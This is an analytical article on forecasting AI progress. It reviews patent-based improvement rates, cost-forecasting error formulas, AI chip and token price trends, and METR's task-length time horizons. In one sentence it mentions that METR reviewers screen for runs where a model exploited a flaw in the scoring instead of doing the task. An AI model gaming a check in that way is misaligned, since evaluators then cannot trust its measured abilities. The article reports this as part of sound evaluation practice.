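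The article also cites estimates that training a large model can emit as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes, and that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $4.6 million. These emissions and expenses would limit the pace of progress only if developers became unwilling or unable to bear them.

The team also repeated the false claim that deep learning has an advantage only on raw numerical data, such as image pixels. Text was the obvious exception, and it had the highest rating of any subfield under their own formula.

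Their last objection was that people cannot easily see how a deep learning model reaches its answer. This is still true, and it matters for safety and for uses in medicine or law, but it did not stop the models from improving. The researchers included interpretability among the qualities that a good measure of AI performance should cover, along with accuracy, speed, energy use and freedom from bias. Rule-based methods would have looked better on such a measure. But the formula was calibrated on quantities like watts per kilogram and transistors per chip, so it does not relate a patent's centrality to how easily people can understand the invention.

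### Technique and application as separate ratings

Rezazadegan and colleagues anticipated the objection that deep learning was visibly thriving. They wrote that their low rating applies to deep learning as a technique, and that the ratings for language and vision already cover what it achieves in those fields. On this reading, a technique can improve slowly while an application that uses it improves quickly.

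The defence is consistent, and there are real cases like it. An application can improve quickly because several of its ingredients, including data and computers, are improving, even if one ingredient changes little. The defence also fits the finding that applications generally have higher improvement rates than techniques, which the team attributed to applications being able to choose the best foundations.

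But separating a technique from its applications makes the technique's rating almost impossible to test. Users only see deep learning at work in some application, so if every success is credited to the application, no result could show that the technique itself was improving quickly. The team also did not keep to this separation. In their conclusion, they contrasted the low rating with deep learning's recent achievements and inferred that its progress could hit a bottleneck in computing power. That is a forecast about deep learning's capabilities, so it is fair to judge it by what deep learning later achieved.

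The low estimate for deep learning is also hard to reconcile with the team's claim that each domain has an intrinsic rate of improvement, so that extra spending does not speed up a slow one. Deep learning received enormous investment and improved quickly. Either the estimate was wrong and deep learning was not slow to begin with, or spending did speed it up, in which case a low rate is a poor reason not to invest in a technique.

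In the researchers' defence, the technique people developed furthest may not be the one with the most potential. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies arguing that AI research has narrowed towards deep learning and neglected alternatives such as symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. The OECD essay describes economies of scale and problems of collective choice that push research in the same direction. Nobody knows how fast rule-based learning would have improved with comparable resources.

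The general rules used to check the ranking do not settle the matter. The team used one of these rules, spillovers from other fields, to explain rule-based learning's high rate, pointing to its use of genetic algorithms, fuzzy logic and Bayesian networks. But their citation analysis shows that neural network patents also draw on many other AI techniques, including fuzzy logic, logic programming and reinforcement learning, so by the same rule deep learning should have had a high rate too.

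### AI progress that leaves no patent

The method assumes that patents reflect AI progress reasonably well. The researchers justified using only US patents by saying that important inventions usually end up patented in the US. Later in the article, they listed several reasons why this is less true of AI and concluded that their results concern the industrial side of the field.

The patent network lacks the inventions that companies keep secret, as well as many that they release as open-source software, such as PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, and Meta's Llama language models. Other ideas appear only in scientific papers. Almost all deep learning depends on backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network adjusts its connections to reduce its errors, but nobody patented it.

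These gaps could bias the rates as well as make them noisier. If an idea that connects hundreds of inventions has no patent, no citation path runs through it, and those inventions look less connected than they are. This may partly explain deep learning's low rating, since so many of its basic ideas came from academic papers. Neither the team nor anyone they cite has tested this explanation.

Patents probably also underrepresent AI techniques and overrepresent applications. Both the United States and Europe restrict patents on abstract inventions, and a new way to train a model can look like pure mathematics to an examiner. The same method is probably easier to protect as part of a product, such as a system that parks a car.

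Patent delays matter more in AI than in most fields. An examiner may take years to grant a patent, so a set of patents that ends in September 2020 mostly describes work from several years earlier. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017. They patented it, but few inventions that build on it could have received patents by 2020. The article cites Vilhelm Verendel, one of Hötte's co-authors, who argues that patents are less useful for technologies in which new ideas arrive faster than patent offices can process them.

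The last problem is that most AI patents in the data apply AI to something else, and their centrality may come from that other technology. A patent on a program that predicts which advertisement a person will click on cites patents on online advertising as well as on prediction. If the advertising patents are central, the method estimates a higher rate of improvement for predictive analytics for reasons unrelated to AI. The team suggested that later work should measure how much each technology contributes to a patent.

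They also proposed adding scientific papers, including preprints, although they had decided against using papers in their own study. Patent applicants have a legal duty to cite earlier inventions, while scientists may cite their own work or papers they did not use. It would help more to follow another of their suggestions and calculate improvement rates directly for AI models whose accuracy or energy use is on record. That would give the formula its first measured AI technologies.

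### Four definitions of an AI patent

Any patent-based estimate also depends on which patents count as AI. Hötte and colleagues compared four ways of identifying the AI patents among US patents from 1990 to 2019.

| Definition | What it looks for | Patents found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | terms for neural networks, robotics and language processing | 54,000 |
| WIPO | AI software and hardware | 159,000 |
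| Science | citations to AI research | 178,000 |
| US patent office | any invention that uses AI, in any field | 595,000 |

Together the four definitions cover 732,000 patents, but only 1.37% of these, or about 10,000, meet all four. Any two definitions overlap by at most 10 to 20%. Depending on the definition, AI patents made up 3% to 17% of all US patents granted in 2019.

Whether AI patenting appears to be speeding up or slowing down depends on how AI patents are defined. Under the keyword and WIPO definitions, it has accelerated since the 2000s. Under the science and patent office definitions, it has slowed in recent years.

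The set of 19,978 patents is a fifth definition of AI, and the narrowest. It is about a third the size of the keyword set and 3% the size of the patent office's. Rezazadegan and colleagues checked it against the patent office's data and found that more than 87% of their patents also counted as AI there. This suggests that most of the set is relevant, but it doesn't measure how many AI patents the set misses. Based on these figures, the set contains about 3% of the patents that the office would include.

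Hötte and colleagues did not calculate centrality, so their comparison can't directly show whether a broader set of patents would have changed the improvement rates. The effect could be large, because the formula is sensitive to centrality. If AI as a whole had an estimated rate of 0.6 and a broader definition lowered its average centrality rank by 0.1, the rate would fall to 0.32, slower than Moore's law. If the broader definition raised the rank by 0.1 instead, the rate would rise to 1.1.

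Newer patent data would reduce the delay but would not settle which inventions count as AI. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) extends the patent office's AI data to 2023 and includes applications that the office publishes before deciding on them. It also changes the method for identifying AI inventions, so an analyst who repeated the 2024 study with these data would have to separate the effect of three more years of invention from the effect of the new definition.

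## Forecasting from past costs, and the cost of AI computing

An analyst who has a technology's cost record can estimate the improvement rate (k) from it, without using patent data, and extend the trend to forecast future costs. Farmer and Lafond worked out a formula for the likely error of such forecasts and checked it against thousands of past forecasts. Two AI series have a cost unit that suits their formula: the computation that a dollar buys in AI chips, and the price of AI output at a fixed level of capability.

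### Shocks that last

The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw the straight line closest to the logarithms of past costs. This method treats deviations from the line as scatter that doesn't affect future costs. If a shortage makes solar modules 20% more expensive this year than the line implies, the forecast for next year still falls on the line.

Farmer and Lafond replace the line with a random walk with drift:

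$$y_t = y_{t-1} - k + n_t$$

Here y is the logarithm of cost in year t, and n is that year's random shock. The technology's volatility, written s below, is the typical size of the shocks (their standard deviation). The forecast now starts from the latest cost, so the effect of the shortage remains until another shock cancels it. Because the shocks add up, the forecast gets less certain every year even if the analyst knows k exactly, whereas scatter around a fixed line would be no larger in twenty years than in one. Over short periods, this model's forecasts were more accurate on average than fixed-line forecasts that other researchers had made from nearly the same data.

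The estimate of k is the total fall in log cost divided by the number of years, so it depends only on the first and last costs.

### How far off a forecast is likely to be

Suppose the analyst has m yearly changes in cost and forecasts τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is

$$s^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which add up one year at a time. The τ²/m comes from the error in estimating the slope k. The forecast error this causes grows in proportion to the horizon, and squaring it gives τ². More data shrink the second term but not the first. With ten years of data, the bracket is 1.1 for a forecast one year ahead and 20 for ten years ahead, so the typical error is a little over four times as large. Once the horizon exceeds the length of the record, the error in k adds more to the bracket than future shocks do.

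Two refinements widen the range. First, the analyst also has to estimate s, often from a few data points, so extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Second, shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond account for this by adding a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each year's change. They settle on θ = 0.63, which roughly doubles the expected squared error over long horizons.

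In their solar forecast, solar modules had k = 0.10 and s = 0.15 over 33 yearly changes, so the median forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 a watt. There is a 5% chance that the cost won't have fallen at all by then, but with θ set to zero that chance would be only about 1%.

### Eight thousand hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals, beer and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated k and s from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast the cost in every later year on record. This produced 8,212 hindcasts, of which they analysed the 6,391 that reached no more than twenty years ahead.

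An error of 30% is large for milk and small for transistors, so they divided each error by the technology's volatility and by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors of all technologies at all horizons should follow a single distribution. The errors fit closely enough to pass a test against simulated data with θ = 0.63, but the model clearly failed with θ = 0.

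Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors, which makes the success a little less convincing. The cost series themselves suggested about 0.25, a value that the same test rejected. The high θ could be making up for something the model lacks, such as a k that changes over time, rather than showing that shocks are twice as persistent as the series suggest. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

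They did test whether k changes. Forecast errors kept shrinking as the window of past data grew from four years to sixteen, by about as much as a constant k would imply. If k had drifted, older data would have been misleading and a short recent window would have given better forecasts. The result supports the patent method's assumption that a technology improves at roughly the same rate for decades. Some trends in the data did change, but not by enough or often enough to ruin the forecasts as a group. Beyond about eleven years, there was some sign that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

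Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which 13 to exclude from their hindcasts, including crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity. This limits what the hindcasts prove, because a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power belonged on that list. The tested error rates therefore apply to technologies already known to improve over the long run, which is a safe assumption for AI chips.

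### Fast technologies are harder to predict

The table compares six of the 53 records. The last column comes from a line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to all 53, in which volatility is about 0.02 + 0.76k. The line accounts for 87% of the variation.

| Technology | k | Time for cost to halve | Measured volatility | Volatility from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 35 years | 0.02 | 0.04 |
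| Solar modules | 0.10 | 6.9 years | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 18 months | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 17 months | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 14 months | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 10 months | 0.83 | 0.66 |

A typical shock changes the cost of transistors by a factor of 1.3 in a year and the cost of DNA sequencing by a factor of 2.3. Transistor costs fall unusually steadily for how fast they fall, so Moore's original law is a poor guide to how predictable fast-improving technologies are in general. DNA sequencing also illustrates the risk of relying on short records. Its 13 years of data give k = 0.84, while the patent method's calibration set has 0.293 for genome sequencing, probably because the two records cover different years.

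Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect faster improvement to be more volatile. They suggest that investors may be trading risk for return, or that whatever drives fast improvement also magnifies its fluctuations.

Because of this link, a forecaster can be fairly confident that a fast technology will get better, but can say very little about how much. In a five-year forecast from ten years of data, with volatility taken from the line, a technology with k = 0.05 has an expected improvement of 1.3-fold, and the 95% range extends by a factor of 1.5 in each direction. At k = 0.5, the expected improvement is 12-fold and the factor is 16. At k = 1.2, the expected improvement is 400-fold and the factor is about 670.

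### Wright's law

Engineers often attribute falling costs to experience. Under Wright's law, which dates to a 1936 study of aircraft, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Each doubling multiplies cost by 2 to the power −w, where w measures the strength of the effect, so w = 0.32 means a 20% fall per doubling.

Time doesn't appear in Wright's law, but it returns if production grows steadily. When cumulative production grows at the exponential rate r, cost falls at the rate

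$$k = w\,r$$

which is Moore's law again. A product with w = 0.32 whose cumulative production grows at r = 0.30 has k = 0.096. Nagy and colleagues compared several such laws in 2013, on a dataset much like Farmer and Lafond's, and found Wright's and Moore's roughly tied for first place.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reran the comparison on 51 products with random-walk versions of both laws, and the two again performed similarly. They also derived an error formula for Wright's law:

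$$s^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{r_p^2 + \sigma_x^2}\right)$$

Here r_p is the average past growth rate of cumulative production, r_f is its future growth rate, and σ_x² is the variance of past growth. If production always grows at the same rate, the fraction equals one and the formula is the same as for the random walk. Uneven past growth makes the fraction smaller, because an analyst can measure the effect of production only if its growth rate varies. In practice the rate varies little, because one bad year changes a running total only slightly. In the data, cumulative production follows a fairly smooth exponential.

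The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing at a constant exponential rate. If r in the example above falls from 0.30 to 0.10, k falls from 0.096 to 0.032 under Wright's law but stays the same under Moore's law. Which law is right depends on whether production causes the improvement, and the evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on domains where experience, measured by yearly patent output, did not grow exponentially but costs still fell exponentially. They also note that causation can run the other way, because a cheaper product sells more. Their tests gave Wright's law an advantage, because they used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

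### Solar, wind and a floor under the price

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) shows how practitioners use these methods now. It draws on about 20,000 data points on the cost of solar and wind power, and splits the total cost into parts instead of extrapolating it. Solar module prices have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, as have the other costs of building a solar farm, such as wiring and permits. Wind turbine prices have fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install.

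When one part of a total cost shrinks and another stays fixed, the total falls more and more slowly, because the fixed part makes up a growing share of it. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind power will cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and approach a floor of about $35, while solar continues down to about $8. A forecast using a single k fitted to past wind costs would not include that floor.

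They chose Moore's law for the main forecast "for simplicity", and expect its forecasts to diverge from those of Wright's law soon. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth in deployment has to slow before then. With a plausible slowdown, Wright's law gives a forecast for solar of $12 to $15 in 2050 instead of $8. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast. They also cite a study of production during the Second World War, which found that higher demand did push prices down, but that Wright's law and a plain exponential trend predicted about equally well.

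### Computation per dollar

Epoch AI has estimated the computing performance that buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, adjusting for inflation and weighting each chip by its share of spending. Its fitted trend is a gain of 49% a year (k = 0.40), or a doubling every 21 months. Comparing two Nvidia chips gives the same k over nine years. The GB300, which Nvidia began selling in volume in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016.

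The forecasting method gives a slightly lower rate of improvement, because it uses only the first and last data points. Compared with an H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at its 2025 price, the average dollar bought 0.92 times as much computing power in early 2023 and 2.32 times as much in late 2025, so k = 0.34 a year. Volatility is between 0.19 and 0.25 a year, depending on how persistent the shocks are. The line fitted to the 53 technologies predicts a volatility of 0.28 at that rate of improvement, so by this measure AI chips are typical of fast-improving technologies.

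The following forecasts apply Farmer and Lafond's formula, with θ = 0.63, to these quarterly figures. The first two are hindcasts.

| Data up to | Forecast for | Forecast | 95% range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Late 2025 | 1.05 | 0.6–1.8 | 2.32 |
| Late 2024 | Late 2025 | 1.56 | 0.8–3.0 | 2.32 |
| Late 2025 | Late 2026 | 3.3 | 1.7–6.2 | not yet available |
| Late 2025 | Late 2027 | 4.6 | 1.6–13 | not yet available |

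The outcome fell well outside the range of the hindcast from mid-2024. Until then performance per dollar had risen steadily, by only 6% a year, so both k and volatility looked small. Buyers then moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and performance per dollar began to double roughly every year. A hindcast using the same method from two quarters later, after the first Blackwell sales, gave a range that included the outcome.

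The failure happens because each new generation of chips arrives all at once and takes about a year to dominate sales, so improvement comes in long spurts. In these data, the correlation between one quarter's change and the next is about 0.6, but Farmer and Lafond's form of persistence cannot produce a correlation above 0.5. The estimate of k will be too low if the record starts in the middle of a generation and too high if it starts just after a launch. The record should therefore cover several generations, but eleven quarterly changes cover barely more than one.

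Production can't easily explain the spurt. Chip buyers spent about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Counted from the start of 2023, the cumulative performance sold grew almost fivefold during 2024 but only about three and a half times during 2025. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. Including sales from before 2023 would narrow the difference in production growth, but Wright's law would still need production growth to speed up markedly in 2025. As with solar power, the law matters more for future progress, since spending cannot keep growing 15-fold every three years.

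Epoch AI's figures also use each chip's peak speed on paper and its purchase price, but software, memory and networking determine how much of that speed a user gets. Google's and Amazon's chips are listed at the price the companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look like better value. Firms that rent computing power face a different price. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that rental prices for AI chips had risen in 2026 while the price of AI output fell. A chip can offer more performance per dollar than its predecessor while a shortage makes every chip more expensive to rent.

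### The price of AI output

AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word. Prices per token are easy to find but hard to compare over time, because the models change. Epoch AI therefore tracked the lowest price of any model that reached a fixed benchmark score. A million tokens from the cheapest model that matched GPT-3's score on the MMLU exam cost $60 at the end of 2021, $20 a year later, $0.20 at the end of 2023 and $0.07 at the end of 2024.

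Over those three years k was 2.25, which means the price halved every 3.7 months, and volatility was 2.0. The line fitted to the 53 technologies predicts a volatility of 1.7 at that speed, although none of them had a k above 0.84. If the link between speed and volatility extends this far, prices of AI output should be extremely hard to forecast, and they have been. A forecast made at the end of 2022, using the only yearly change then available, would have put the price a year later at $6.67, 33 times too high. A forecast made at the end of 2023 would have put the price a year later at about one cent, six times too low.

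The lowest price of a model matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. In one week of that period it dropped twelvefold, when a small Anthropic model came out seven days after a large one from Mistral. Methods did not improve twelvefold in that week, so the series reflects release dates and pricing decisions as well as progress. It also can't rise, because it tracks the lowest price so far, whereas Farmer and Lafond's model allows for shocks in both directions.

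Epoch AI fitted price trends to many benchmarks and scores. Prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold (k = 3.9), and Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines might not last. In late 2024, the venture capital firm a16z had described the decline as tenfold a year (k = 2.3).

Later data fit the investors' lower figure better. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Among the models offering the best performance for their price, the cost of a given GPQA score fell 5.3-fold a year, and the cost of a given score on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, fell 11.7-fold. On a software benchmark the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% interval ranged from a rise in cost to a 32-fold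 fall.

A forecast using a rate of 50-fold a year would have been wrong by a factor of four to eleven after one year. The comparison isn't a clean hindcast because the periods overlap. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to their cost measure, the later period, and having almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Gundlach and colleagues also split the decline into causes, much as Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so competition should already have pushed its price close to cost. They therefore treat the part of the decline that open-weight models did not share as the effect of competition. They then subtract the improvement in hardware and credit the rest to better methods. The values of k for the three parts add up to the k for the whole decline.

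| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Hardware | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Total | 1.67 | 2.46 |

The "percent per year" ambiguity affects the hardware row. Gundlach and colleagues use a 30% annual fall in cost, which gives 0.36, but the title of the analysis they cite describes a 30% gain in performance per dollar, which would give 0.26. Using the lower figure would move the difference into the row for algorithmic progress.

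The split is useful because the parts won't last equally long. Competition is a temporary source of decline, since a company can cut its profit margin only until there is nothing left to cut, and on AIME it accounted for more than a third of the total. If it ran out and the rest continued, k would fall from 2.46 to about 1.5. Unlike the price of wind power, though, the price of AI output would have no floor, because it equals computation per answer times the cost of computation times a markup. If one factor stops falling, the price still falls at the combined rate of the others.

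A forecast requires a volatility as well as a rate, and three yearly changes are far too few to estimate volatility. Using the MMLU series alone, the 95% range for one year ahead would extend by a factor of more than 20,000 in each direction. Taking the volatility from the line through the 53 technologies gives a more usable forecast. For GPQA, starting from November 2025, the median forecast is a 5-fold fall in price after one year and a 28-fold fall after two. The 95% range for the first year still runs from a 78-fold fall to a price nearly three times higher, although the lowest price to date cannot rise.

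Data for 2026 are consistent with a steep fall in prices but don't test the forecast properly, because few of them hold capability fixed. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that the effective price firms pay for tokens fell by 41% between March and September (k = 1.1), but firms may have switched to better models or to weaker, cheaper ones. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, noted that no single token price captures the whole market, though several public indexes had fallen sharply. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, grouped models by price tier and found slower declines, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models (k = 0.63) and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones (k = 0.45). Models within a tier improve over time, so these rates should be lower than the rate at fixed capability.

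One case from 2026 does hold capability fixed, because the model stayed the same. On July 30, five weeks after announcing its small GPT-5.6 Luna model, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80%. In logarithms, the price fell by 1.61 in one day, almost a year of decline at the GPQA rate. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), OpenAI's own comparison shows that without the cut Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese rival. A decision like this is a shock in Farmer and Lafond's sense, since later prices start from the new level, but it reveals little about how fast the technology improved.

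### Cheaper computation is an input

Computation per dollar measures what AI developers buy, but the capability they get from it also depends on how much they spend and how well they use it. Hardware improved at a rate k of about 0.3 to 0.4, while the price of a fixed level of capability fell four to seven times as fast, so an analyst who tracked only hardware would have missed most of the decline in price.

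Prices at fixed capability are more relevant to forecasting AI progress, but they cover only abilities that AI already has. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because each new record took a larger model or longer reasoning. On GPQA, holding the cost of the test constant removes about half of the measured progress. The effect was much smaller on the mathematics and software benchmarks, where the frontier advanced 14% and 12% faster than it did at constant cost.

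How much this matters is in dispute. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so its benefits bring a lasting increase in the cost of every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast, and that Ord's estimate is based on little data. Price records support this reply for capabilities that models have already reached. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell fastest for new, expensive abilities, with declines ranging from 31-fold a year at the highest GPQA scores to 1.7-fold at the lowest.

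But price records for a given level of performance start only when a model first reaches that level. Epoch AI's price series for GPT-4's score on GPQA begins in March 2023, at $37.50, and extrapolating earlier prices could not have predicted that date. To forecast when new abilities will arrive, an analyst needs a record of what the best models can do, such as the length of the tasks they complete, and can apply the same error formula to that record.

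## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known forecasts of AI progress measure it in hours of human work. METR gives each AI model a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs for it. Unlike a benchmark score, an hour is a fixed unit, so analysts can calculate an improvement rate (k) from the horizon's growth and compare it with those of microchips or solar modules. The comparison assumes that human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI.

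### From human hours to a horizon

Version 1.1 of the test, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds or minutes, and the longest take up to about 30 hours. A program checks each answer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead.

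Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes humans t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero at p = 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. A model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 would have a 50% horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its predicted chance of success would be 86% on a 16-minute task and 14% on a 17-hour one. Its 80% horizon would be 26 minutes.

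A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, and is not 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also assume somebody new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

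### Five estimates of the doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025) found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is a growth rate of k = 1.19 per year, more than three times the pace of Moore's law. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. METR's later estimates mostly imply a higher k.

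| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | from 2019 | 7 months | 1.19 |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | from 2019 | 197 days | 1.29 |
| Version 1.1 | from 2023 | 131 days | 1.94 |
| Version 1.1 | from 2024 | 89 days | 2.86 |
| November 2026 update | recent models | 3.6 months | 2.31 |

The 197-day figure still uses the old measurements for models from before 2023, because METR did not test those models again.

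Part of the increase comes from the change in tasks. For models from 2023 onwards, the old set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new set gave 131, although the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR describes progress under the new version as 20% more rapid, which matches the fall in doubling time, but k rose by 26%, from 1.53 to 1.94. Changing the tasks therefore added 0.4 to k, which is more than the improvement rate of Moore's law. Growth has sped up even on the old tasks, which give a doubling time of 109 days for models from 2024.

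By then the best models could do most of the tasks. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months. That is longer than the 89 days in version 1.1, but because the tasks changed, the difference is not evidence of a slowdown.

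### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted how long the horizon would be at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because the horizon might recently have begun to double faster, Cotra set the median forecast higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

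Seven weeks later, Cotra withdrew it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Of the test's 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, four of them reliably. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by then, if anyone could still measure it.

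Farmer and Lafond's random walk restarts from the latest value and keeps the old growth rate, so it would also have led a forecaster to revise, but by less. A task length of 12 hours in February, growing at k = 1.19, becomes about 35 hours at the end of December. Reaching 100 hours by then would require a k of about 2.3, or a doubling every three and a half months.

By November, according to Faisal, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon had reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and was 1.7 times the median. It was close to the random walk's 35 hours and well short of 100 hours. The comparison is rough because the figure is rounded and second-hand, comes from a new set of tasks, and may not describe the best model. Some weeks of the year also remained, but at a doubling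 every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months. The January forecast was probably too low and the March one too high.

The original paper's forecast now looks too slow as well. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and predicted that the horizon would exceed one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would pass 167 hours in mid-2027 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, and in early 2028 even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

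### How wide the range should have been

Cotra set the percentiles by judgement, whereas Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a range based on the record of other technologies. Their line fitted to 53 technologies gives a volatility of 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.19 = 0.92 at k = 1.19. For a forecast one year ahead from five yearly changes, the bracketed term in the formula is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, and its square root is 1.10. The typical error is therefore 0.92 × 1.10 = 1.01 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 2.75. Allowing for persistent shocks changes the factor to 2.7, since persistence hardly matters over a single year.

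In version 1.1, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in late November 2025. At k = 1.19, the forecast for a year later is 17.5 hours, with a one-standard-deviation range of 6.5 to 47 hours. A working week falls within that range, at about the 80th percentile, as it did in Cotra's forecast. The next table repeats the calculation for the faster trends that a forecaster could have chosen from the same data.

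| Trend used | Forecast for late 2026 | One standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months per doubling, five years of data | 17.5 hours | factor of 2.7 | 6.5–47 hours |
| 131 days, three years of data | 37 hours | factor of 5.2 | 7–190 hours |
| 89 days, two years of data | 93 hours | factor of 12 | 8–1,100 hours |

The trend from 2023 would have predicted the outcome almost exactly, but nobody could have known in January that it was the one to use. All three ranges contain the outcome, but this is weak evidence for the forecasts because the widest range runs from one working day to more than half a working year.

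An employer could not have used even the narrowest range to tell whether AI agents would manage a day's work or a week's. That range also leaves a 12% chance that the horizon would not grow, although a record can't fall. It is mainly useful for checking whether a forecast is overconfident. Cotra gave a 60% chance that the result would fall between 15 and 40 hours, but the formula puts that chance at about 36%. The 12-hour horizon in February was only about 1.3 standard deviations above trend for so short a period, although it seemed to refute the January forecast.

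The formula may be wrong for AI. A k of 1.19 is higher than that of any of the 53 technologies, so the volatility is extrapolated from slower technologies, and METR has too few data points to estimate it directly. The horizon grew at k = 1.5 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, then at k = 2.5 in the following year. A volatility of 0.9 is compatible with that difference, but so are much smaller values. The formula also assumes that the trend is exponential. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models to the version 1.1 data. They fit equally well but give very different forecasts.

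### A ceiling at 16 hours

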